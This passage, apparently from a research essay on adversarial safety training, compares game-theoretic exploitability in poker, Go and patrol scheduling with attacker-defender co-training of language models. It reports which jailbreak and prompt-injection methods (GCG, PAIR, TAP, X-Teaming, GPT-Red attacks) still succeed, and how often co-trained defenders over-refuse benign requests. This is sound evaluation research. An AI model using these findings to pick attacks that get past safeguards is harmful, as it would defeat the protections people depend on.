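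An algorithm called CFR+ found the strategy by playing against itself. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than what it played, then chooses actions in proportion to these totals. A cluster of 200 computers made 1,579 passes through the whole game in 68.5 days, using about 900 core-years.

They then calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against Cepheus. Because Cepheus's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces only chance and hidden cards. The calculation can work backwards from the ends of hands, choosing the opponent's most profitable action at each point, given how likely Cepheus is to hold each hand after the play so far. This requires a pass through every branch of the game tree, which researchers long thought impossible for a game of this size, until a method published in 2011 greatly cut the work by using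 what the players cannot see and regularities in the payoffs.

A perfect counter-strategy would win an average of 0.986 mbb per hand against the strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed for heads-up limit hold'em. An mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues had set 1 mbb per hand as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. In their example, someone who won at that rate with the perfect counter-strategy, playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

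This was possible because players never have more than three options and the rules settle who wins and how much. The strategy is a table of probabilities that fits on 10.9 terabytes of disk, so the researchers could look up what Cepheus would do in any situation. They also tested the exploitability calculation on small games, and against independent calculations for simple strategies, before relying on it.

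The result does not depend on the theory behind the training, so a reviewer has to trust the exploitability measurement but not the training. In the standard version of the algorithm, the strategy that approaches equilibrium is the average of all the strategies played during the run. Bowling and colleagues used the final strategy instead, because in their experience its exploitability also fell to zero. When they later measured the average strategy, it was more exploitable, so they discarded it. They could depart from the standard method because they could measure how exploitable the resulting strategy was.

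The exact figures also show that ordinary matches are a poor measure of exploitability. The table gives the losses of some earlier programs against Cepheus and against a perfect opponent.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a perfect opponent (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

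Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris. Cepheus is a poor test of other programs because an equilibrium strategy protects against losing but is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues found the same in Leduc poker, a six-card toy game, where a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what it could have taken from a weak program. Tests with an attacking model at equilibrium may similarly understate the weaknesses of any defender other than the one it is in equilibrium with.

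### Programs that solved a smaller game

In no-limit poker, a player can bet any number of chips, which makes the game far too large to traverse. Programmers therefore grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, found a near-equilibrium for this smaller game, and translated each real situation into the nearest one in it. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how well this worked.

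Local best response is a simple attacker with access to the program's strategy. After each action, it updates the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if neither player bet again. Its play is crude but legal, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much on average against the program.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 24 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones. With 97.5% confidence, each lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand to local best response, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The third-placed program was the least exploitable of the four, although the second-placed program had beaten it.

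The lower bound depended heavily on how the attacker played. Local best response, a greedy attacker, won 619 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand from Hyperborean 2013 when it could use 56 bet sizes from the start of each hand. It won 5,062 mbb per hand when it only checked or called for the first two rounds and used the same bet sizes afterwards. In the first test it had been betting too early, with too little information about the hand. That test alone would have underestimated the weakness by at least a factor of eight.

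One of the paper's experiments comes close to the situation in a safety case. It tested a program that had solved a reduced version of the game, which kept all the card information but allowed only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The exact best response within this reduced game won only 90 mbb per hand, a true upper bound for opponents who kept to those four options. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb per hand. With just a few extra sizes, it won 1,849 mbb. Randomising the translation of unfamiliar bets reduced the 2,403 mbb loss only to about 1,981 mbb.

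The original program was close to equilibrium in the game it had solved but very easy to exploit, because opponents were not limited to that game. Lisý and Bowling's attacker did not need a clever strategy to exploit it, only moves that the game left out. Real attackers are likewise not limited to the single prompts used in some training games.

### When the trained attacker finds nothing

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with a learned attacker that works in many games. It combines reinforcement learning with a look-ahead search that uses the defender's own strategy to predict its replies. They first tested whether the attacker found the best response in games small enough to solve exactly.

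In Leduc poker, a version of the attacker that stored its estimates in a table recovered 99.6% of the true exploitability of a player who moves at random. With a neural network, which large games require, the attacker recovered 86%. In a no-limit poker game with about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ situations that a player can tell apart, it recovered 98.9% against the random player, but only 69% against one that always calls. These are good results against easy opponents, but they show that the attacker can miss almost a third of the exploitability of even a very simple player.

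A chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows that an attacker can fail to beat a program that is still exploitable. They trained their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and attacked successive versions of it. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more, and repeated runs gave similar results. But the copy was not a strong player. With search, it could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels, so opponents that could outplay it already existed. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker failed because it started from random play and never won a game, so it had no signal to learn from.

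Attackers trained against language models have the same difficulty. If a defender refuses nearly everything an untrained attacker sends, the attacker gets almost the same score on every attempt and learns little. An attack success rate near zero at the end of training may then reflect how hard it was for the attacker to start learning.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability in games like chess doesn't distinguish a strong player with one obscure weakness from a player who always resigns, because both can be beaten every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a way to win. This suits misuse safety cases well, since the claim tree described earlier already depends on how much effort it takes to evade safeguards. However, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum effort required, and a safety case needs a lower bound.

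### Superhuman Go programs and their adversaries

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so if self-play produced robust players anywhere, it should have done so in Go.

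Researchers trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversaries improved. The adversaries learned only from their own moves, and when they searched ahead they used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

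Training a second adversary, against the patched version, took about 14% of KataGo's training computation and exposed a different weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on expensive hardware. If the players take each colour equally often, the game value is a 50% win rate, so a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

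The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A strong human player on the team learned the attack from its game records and, without computer assistance, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The attack took substantial resources to find but very few to copy. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

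KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's approach with more hand-made positions and longer training. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, much like attacker-defender training for language models. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, in case the old design was causing the blind spot. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did.

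| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

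The adversary in the first row used about 6% of the defender's training computation and won with a new attack, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The separately trained adversary in the fourth and fifth rows used less than 5%. It worked at low search but stalled at 4,096 positions per move, so the nine rounds made the defender harder to attack. The final adversary from the nine rounds used 26% of the defender's computation and kept working at much higher search.

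During the nine rounds, each defender learned to beat the adversary it had just faced more than 95% of the time, and it also beat all the earlier ones. In each round, testing the defender against every known attack would have given an excellent result. But each new adversary usually beat the newest defender, as well as the older ones. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. A human who has learned to defend against one of them can easily handle the others, but the network had to learn each one separately.

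In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly against its defender, but the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat those defenders too, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. An attacker would also fail to make headway against a defender at equilibrium, so someone who stopped in one of those rounds could have mistaken the adversary's stalled training for evidence of equilibrium.

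Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They chose Go partly because it has advantages that language models lack. The attacker has few legal moves at each turn, and making a Go program harder to beat has no downside, whereas a chatbot that refuses more requests becomes less useful. Later training methods may do better, but these 2024 results are strong evidence against assuming, without further checks, that an attacker-defender training run has ended at an equilibrium.

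### Patrol schedules

Game theorists have also applied equilibrium strategies against real adversaries. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes security games, in which a defender has too few patrols to cover every target. The defender commits to a random schedule, and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard (with a system called PROTECT) and Los Angeles International Airport (with one called ARMOR) have used schedules based on this model.

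In the basic model of security patrols, a target's value to each side depends only on whether a patrol covers it, so the attacker's best response is easy to compute by comparing the targets. Suppose there is one patrol and two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 10 to the attacker at terminal 1 and 5 at terminal 2, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. The best schedule guards terminal 1 two-thirds of the time and terminal 2 one-third of the time. Attacking either terminal is then worth about 3.3 on average, and no attacker in the model can do better.

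This upper bound is exact, but the values 10 and 5 are guesses about what attackers want. If an attack on terminal 2 is worth 20, the attacker gets 13.3 there under the same schedule. The best schedule for the true values would have limited the attacker to 6.7, so the old schedule's exploitability is 6.7, not zero. A third target missing from the planners' list would also invalidate the bound.

Kim and colleagues say that security games have a "proven track record", citing the agencies that adopted them and savings of over $100 million for the US government. This is evidence that the schedules are practical and use staff efficiently, but it does not measure exploitability. An airport's ordinary record could hardly do so, because attacks are rare and a year without one could mean that the schedule deterred attackers or that nobody was planning an attack. The attackers' true values are also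 unobservable. The mathematics can show that a schedule is the best one given the planners' beliefs, but those beliefs still have to be justified.

The model is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker knows the schedule. A defence that performs well under this assumption does not rely on secrecy, which is useful in a safety case because attackers can learn a lot about a chatbot's defences by probing them. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide how to divide limited reviewers among areas such as medicine, law and coding when testing language models. They consider setting the payoffs a central difficulty there too, because the payoffs have to reflect rare, severe harms.

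### The Red Teaming Game

Go researchers had suggested that training against a population of opponents might be more robust than self-play. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. The paper was an early attempt to treat attacks on chatbots as a game, and it reported an exploitability figure.

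In the Red Teaming Game, two 3-billion-parameter models, an attacker and a defender, hold a three-round conversation. The opening prompt comes from a fixed dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A judge model scores the toxicity of each answer. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

The researchers train a population of attackers and a population of defenders. In each iteration, a new attacker trains against a mixture of the existing defenders, and a new defender against a mixture of the existing attackers. They then play the attackers against the defenders, record the results in a payoff table, and compute near-equilibrium mixtures for both sides. After 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The attack success rate, here the share of answers that the judge scored as toxic, fell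 from 52% to 1% on the opening prompts and settled at about 10% in the later rounds.

Ma and colleagues interpret the fall in exploitability as convergence to an approximate equilibrium and argue that the defender is therefore resilient against a wide range of attacks. Whether this follows depends on which attackers their exploitability figure covers. Under their definition of the equilibrium they computed, a player can switch only to mixtures of models already in the population, which starts with one model on each side and gains one per iteration. Their appendix also describes exploitability in terms of a newly trained best response, which would slightly enlarge this set.

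On either reading, the attackers in the comparison all came from one training procedure. They were 3-billion-parameter models that started from the same fine-tuned attacker and had two turns to write. The figure does not measure robustness to skilled humans, larger models, automated searches over strings of characters, or longer conversations. For a fixed population, solving the payoff table exactly could even bring exploitability to zero without changing any of the models. The poker program that lost 90 mbb per hand within its own bet sizes and over 2,400 outside them also had a bound that covered only a limited set of strategies, but that bound at least came from a search of every strategy inside the reduced game.

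The number 0.8 is also hard to interpret. It is the sum of the attackers' and defenders' possible gains, so only part of it may concern safety. It is in units of the judge's toxicity score, whose averages in the paper's results range from about −15 to +10, and it cannot be converted into an attack success rate. The judge's scoring is also questionable. It gave a score of 15, meaning highly harmful, to an exchange in which a chatbot wrote ordinary news headlines about Donald Trump, while another toxicity detector, Perspective API, did not flag it.

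The experiments support a more modest claim, that population training is a good way to search for attacks. A defender trained against one fixed attacker held that attacker to an average toxicity of −9.65, well within the safe range, but the average rose to +7.43 against an attacker from the population method. Population training exposed weaknesses that training against a fixed opponent had missed. The exploitability figure measures how much this search was still finding with its own methods.

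### When a bound has held

In these cases, an upper bound on exploitability held when the game included every move a real opponent could make, the payoffs were correct, and somebody had computed the best response by exhaustive search.

| Case | Does the game include every real move? | Are the payoffs known? | Is the search for the best response exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
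| No-limit poker with four options | No | Yes | Yes, within the four options |
| Go | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patrol schedules | Only the listed targets | Estimated | Yes, within the model |
| Red Teaming Game | No | A judge model's scores | No |

Cepheus also stayed fixed after the check. A new version of a program needs a new check, even if the change was meant to improve it. KataGo's developers released stronger networks regularly, and Wang and colleagues found that an attack tuned to one version often failed against another, which suggests that each version had its own weaknesses.

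A developer can formally meet the first condition for a chatbot that accepts free text by defining a legal move as any text up to a certain length, over any number of turns. The resulting game, like KataGo's, is too large to search. Its payoffs must also be estimated, as in patrol planning, because a judge has to estimate how harmful each answer is.

A developer can still get an upper bound by restricting the deployment until it matches a game that they can search. For example, if a company offers a model only through a form with 10,000 possible inputs and no free text, it can test every input many times. If 3,000 sampled answers to one input are all safe, the chance of an unsafe answer to that input is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming that the judge is right and the samples are independent. This works because users can submit only the inputs on the form, whereas the poker program's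 opponents could bet amounts other than its four sizes. The bound would no longer hold if the company added a free-text box.

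## How co-trained models fare against attacks they did not train on

Nobody can search every prompt for the best attack on a chatbot, so researchers who train an attacker and a defender together then test the defender on attacks that were not part of the training. In most published experiments, co-training makes the defender much harder to break, but at least one well-known attack still works.

### One round of training

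Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, has a simple loop, because a single language model plays both roles. Each round has five steps:

1. The training program draws a seed prompt from a pool of 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half benign. The pool comes from a public dataset called WildJailbreak.
2. The model, under the attacker's instructions, reasons privately and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise while keeping its intent, and a benign seed should look suspicious while staying harmless.
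3. The same model, under the defender's instructions, sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
4. A judge, the classifier WildGuard-7B, labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The program turns these labels into a score for each role and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour in each role more likely.

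The benign seeds are there because a defender who met only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

MAGIC and AdvGame follow this outline but use a separate model for each role. Wen and colleagues first train MAGIC's attacker on examples of 20 known rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. MAGIC then trains its two models in turn, while AdvGame trains both at the same time. All three methods start from plain requests in WildJailbreak and leave the attacker to invent ways to disguise them.

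### Attacks the game left out

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, four of which had already been through ordinary safety training. WildJailbreak also contains disguised harmful requests, which were not among the training seeds. Before co-training, those four models gave harmful answers to between 68% and 87% of these requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 21% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 54% (Qwen2.5-3B).

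Attacks spread over a conversation were harder to stop. In X-Teaming, one model plans a conversation and another conducts it, adapting to the target's replies. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion one, and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion one. Self-RedTeam's game has one prompt and one answer, so the defender never faced a conversation in training, just as the defender in the earlier example never faced style C.

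Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns by changing the attacker's instructions, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, down from 94.9%. They count an attack on a request as successful if any of ten attempts works. The success rate of single attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. If each attempt independently had a 43% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on more than 99% of requests, so some requests must be much harder to get through than others. The rate per request matters more for a safety case, because a person who wants dangerous help can try again.

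AdvGame's gains were much larger but uneven. Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B against three public attack programs and AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten tries per request. Two of the public programs, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the target's answers. The third, GCG, uses the target's weights to search for strings of characters that make it comply, and these strings usually look like nonsense. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each attack got the target to answer.

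| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender is several times more robust than Self-RedTeam's against PAIR and TAP. Against GCG, it is much more robust than the original model but no better than Self-RedTeam's defender. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left attacks like GCG out of training. The penalty for straying from the reference model keeps the attacker's prompts readable, and they suggest that a separate filter could catch nonsense strings. A safety case for the whole system could rely on that filter, but would also need evidence about the filter.

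AdvGame's own attacker still succeeded on 11.3% of requests, although the defender had trained against it. Training could still have reached equilibrium, because AdvGame's equilibrium allows some harmful answers. Reaching that equilibrium, or coming close, would therefore not be enough to support a claim that the model won't give even one dangerous answer.

The measured gain also depends on who measures it. The MAGIC and AdvGame papers both report tests of the publicly released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B. The next table compares their results with those in the Self-RedTeam paper, giving the attack success rate per prompt before and after co-training. WildGuardTest and HarmBench are collections of disguised harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online.

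| Benchmark | Self-RedTeam's developers | MAGIC's developers | AdvGame's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

All three groups found a clear improvement on the first three benchmarks, but only Self-RedTeam's developers found one on DAN. The groups used different judges, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a reviewer who had seen only the first column would have credited the defence with a gain on DAN that the other two groups did not find.

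### What the moving attacker adds

The case for treating safety training as a game depends on the attacker's ability to adapt. To test this, each of the three projects trained a defender against an attacker that did not learn to attack better. Self-RedTeam used a fixed set of attacks, MAGIC used its attacker as it stood after initial training, and AdvGame used an attacker that learned only the output format. The table shows the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests and, where reported, the share of similar-looking benign requests that the defender answered.

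| Method | Harmful, fixed attacker | Harmful, learning attacker | Benign answered, fixed attacker | Benign answered, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Qwen2.5-14B) | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| MAGIC (Qwen2.5-7B) | 12.7% | 19.8% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame (Qwen2.5-7B) | 16.6% | 8.5% | not reported | not reported |

Training against a learning attacker made the defender safer in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC, it made the defender less safe on this benchmark than training against a frozen attacker did, but more willing to answer benign requests. Wen and colleagues reasonably present this as a better balance, but for a misuse safety case, the defender trained against the frozen attacker would have been the stronger one on this test.

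Other design choices mattered more in AdvGame than whether the attacker learned. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When they generated training conversations with each model's latest weights instead of the usual running average of its recent weights, the rate rose to 49.5%. These choices don't appear in any of the equilibrium theorems. AdvGame's WildJailbreak figures are also a less independent test than the others, because the team used disguised WildJailbreak prompts to monitor training.

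The best evidence that an inventive attacker helps comes from *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The attacker receives no jailbreak templates or examples. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed, convincing answer and one for keeping the original intent, so an attack that fails at either gets a low reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the attacks the attacker found, then tested the trained model on five other attack families. Their main measure, the StrongREJECT score, is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises towards 1 as the answer becomes more specific and convincing.

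The average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When the team repeated the training with recorded PAIR attacks instead of their own attacker's, the average fell by only 28.6%. That defender did well against PAIR but much worse against the other attack families. A defence can therefore overfit to the attacks it trains on, and in this experiment attacks found by optimising for reward transferred more widely. But the experiment covers only one model and one alternative source of attacks.

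CHASE also shows how much the result depends on whether the attacker can react. Recorded PAIR prompts from a public benchmark had a 0% success rate against the CHASE defender. When PAIR ran live and could respond to the defender's answers, the defender refused only 11% of attacks on requests from the same benchmark, the same share as before training. Its answers did become somewhat less useful to an attacker, with the score falling from 0.705 to 0.565. On one of the two benchmarks, translating requests into languages with little training data worked slightly better after the defender was trained, although the score stayed low, at 0.115.

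Safety gains often come with more refusals of harmless requests. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It answered 8% of those set in games or fiction, which is also a common setting for jailbreaks. Its score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50. One version of AdvGame for Llama-3.1-8B cut GCG's success rate to 9.4%, compared with 24.4% for the main version, but answered only 46% of WildJailbreak's benign requests. A developer can use that version's attack figures in a safety case only if it is willing to ship that version.

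### Signs that look like convergence

The researchers cannot measure the distance to equilibrium directly, so they look for signs that training has settled. The most obvious is that the defender stops losing, but a defender with a better training record can still be the worse defence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks quickly reached a near-perfect harmlessness rate, and it refused correctly more often in training than the self-play defender. On WildJailbreak, however, its 14-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 51% of the time, against 27% for the self-play version. (These versions lack an extra training step that preserves conversational ability, so the figures differ from those in the last table.)

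Rewards can mislead in the same way when the players learn to exploit the judge. In the AdvGame run whose judge scored answers one at a time, both players appeared to earn higher rewards than in the main run, yet the defender did worse on every safety benchmark the team reported. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause. Their runs ended after 48 hours or 1,000 training steps, whichever came first, rather than when a test showed that the players had reached equilibrium.

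Wen and colleagues say that their game reached an equilibrium. They saved MAGIC's attacker and defender at several stages of training and played every saved attacker against every saved defender, using 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker improved early on, then had more difficulty making progress as the defender adapted, from which Wen and colleagues conclude that the game stabilised.

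This comparison covers only attackers from the same training run. The Go experiments showed that an attacker that has stopped finding new attacks produces the same pattern as one facing an unbeatable defender. Here, direct evidence supports the first explanation. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that also writes prompts in ordinary language, got harmful answers to 54.7% of HarmBench requests from the same kind of defender. At the subgame perfect equilibrium of MAGIC's game, the defender would have answered all of those requests safely. The test used a different judge from the training, so the training judge may have passed some of these answers, but disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain harmful answers to more than half of all requests.

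Markasserithodi and colleagues point to shrinking gains over three cycles of attack and defence. The average StrongREJECT score ended 76% below its starting point, and each cycle reduced it by less than the one before. But some slowdown is inevitable, because the score cannot go below zero and so has less room to fall each time. The first cycle removed 43% of the score, and the next two removed an average of about 35% of what was left each time. That is slower progress but far from a plateau, and a fourth cycle would probably have exposed more weaknesses to fix.

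*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of MAGIC's developers, formally defines two ways that training can settle without the defender becoming safe. According to the paper, standard co-training "converges to a shallow equilibrium that underestimates the true safety gap". The attacker collapses onto a few attacks that work well, so the defender trains on a narrow sample. The defender also forgets how to handle attacks that the attacker has stopped using.

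To measure collapse, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which gives 120 cells. They calculate the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells, a measure of how evenly it spreads its attacks, and divide by the highest possible value:

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}.$$

The score is 1 for an attacker that uses every cell equally, 0 for one that uses a single cell, and about 0.34 for one that divides its attempts evenly among five cells. An attacker that scores below a chosen threshold counts as collapsed. Self-RedTeam's results suggest why collapse is worth checking for. When Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time. Their self-play attacker was more varied, but its effective number of tactics was still only 4.6.

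The definition of forgetting compares two moments in training. Take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier time $t_0$, replay them against the defender at a later time $t$, and average the change in their success rates:

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right].$$

The defender counts as having forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small tolerance, but this test can miss forgetting when attacks start with a high success rate. Suppose a group of attacks succeeds 90% of the time at first, the defender learns to hold them to 5%, and their success rate later climbs back to 80%. The defender has forgotten what it learned, but $F$ is −10 percentage points. A reviewer would learn more by comparing the current rate with the lowest rate the defender ever achieved.

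DACE's remedy gives the attacker a bonus for attacks in neglected cells and keeps an archive of successful attacks for the defender to train on. The archive records how often each attack succeeds or fails on replay, gives older results less weight, and usually replays the attacks that seem most dangerous. It also drops attacks that seem harmless, and with the default settings, two failed replays are enough to remove an attack that has worked once. An attack that works 30% of the time has about an even chance of failing twice in a row, so the archive can easily discard attacks that would still be useful to someone willing to retry. Yu and colleagues report better robustness to unfamiliar attacks and a more varied attacker. That is evidence that earlier co-training runs had settled too soon, but a run that avoids collapse has not necessarily reached equilibrium.

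### GPT-Red

The experiments so far used small open models and modest computation. A much larger run might come closer to a worst case. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. They say this was the largest published safety training run as of July 2026.

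GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. In each game, GPT-Red may edit one designated part of what the defender will see. It can first test drafts on the defender and study the responses. The program then checks that the final attack obeys the rules, inserts it, and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red scores if the attack works, and the defender scores if it resists and finishes its task.

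In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders. Wallace and colleagues also played saved attackers against saved defenders from different stages of a smaller run, much as MAGIC's developers did. Later attackers did better against almost every defender. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and rose when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues call this healthy learning but do not claim that the game reached an equilibrium.

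OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, a production model. The defenders that Wallace and colleagues name for the main GPT-Red run go up to GPT-5.5, so an equilibrium in that game would not by itself say anything about GPT-5.6. The evidence for GPT-5.6 consists of tests, and its robustness varies with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red writes new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Under 4% succeed |
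| The attacks that people wrote for that competition | None succeed |
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks, and whole datasets and task areas kept out of training | The model resists from just over 50% to 89% |

The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, measured on scenarios that GPT-5.6 had not trained on but with the same attacker it trained against. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 64% of the time, although the X-Teaming results suggest that real attempts are not independent. Wallace and colleagues note that the test leaves out the deployed model's other safeguards, which should make real attacks harder.

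The third row reports a harder test. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's stored attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded from training one dataset from each area and all of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs programs. Some of the failures may not be real, because labelling errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible on OpenAI's tests. Still, the range shows that even after a very large training run, the model is considerably less robust against attacks chosen for their strength and when doing unfamiliar tasks.

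GPT-Red is weaker evidence about misuse than its scale suggests. A model can resist many prompt injections by following a rule about where an instruction came from, since a web page has no authority to give orders. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows, so the model has to judge the purpose of the request. OpenAI did build training games for jailbreaks, which scored answers by how close they came to a maximally harmful one. But Wallace and colleagues report no jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 and say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. The jailbreak games also reject attacks that do not look like plausible conversations, which keeps the attacker realistic but excludes nonsense strings like those GCG finds, which AdvGame also excluded.

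### The average attack and the strongest one

Researchers usually summarise these experiments by the average improvement over several attacks, but someone misusing a model will use whichever attack works best. The table therefore compares the average with the result for the strongest attack, for the four methods with reported results against several automated attacks. For the first three, the average is the plain mean of the attack success rates, and for CHASE it is the mean StrongREJECT score. The strongest attack is the one that worked best on the original model, and in every case it also worked best after training.

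| Method | Average over attacks | Fall | Strongest attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.0% → 44.0% | 24% | X-Teaming, 88.0% → 80.0% | 9% |
| MAGIC (Qwen2.5-7B) | 55.0% → 30.3% | 45% | AutoDAN-Turbo, 75.0% → 54.7% | 27% |
| AdvGame (Qwen2.5-7B) | 52.8% → 13.5% | 75% | GCG, 61.6% → 25.3% | 59% |
| CHASE (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.479 → 0.272 | 43% | PAIR, 0.705 → 0.565 | 20% |

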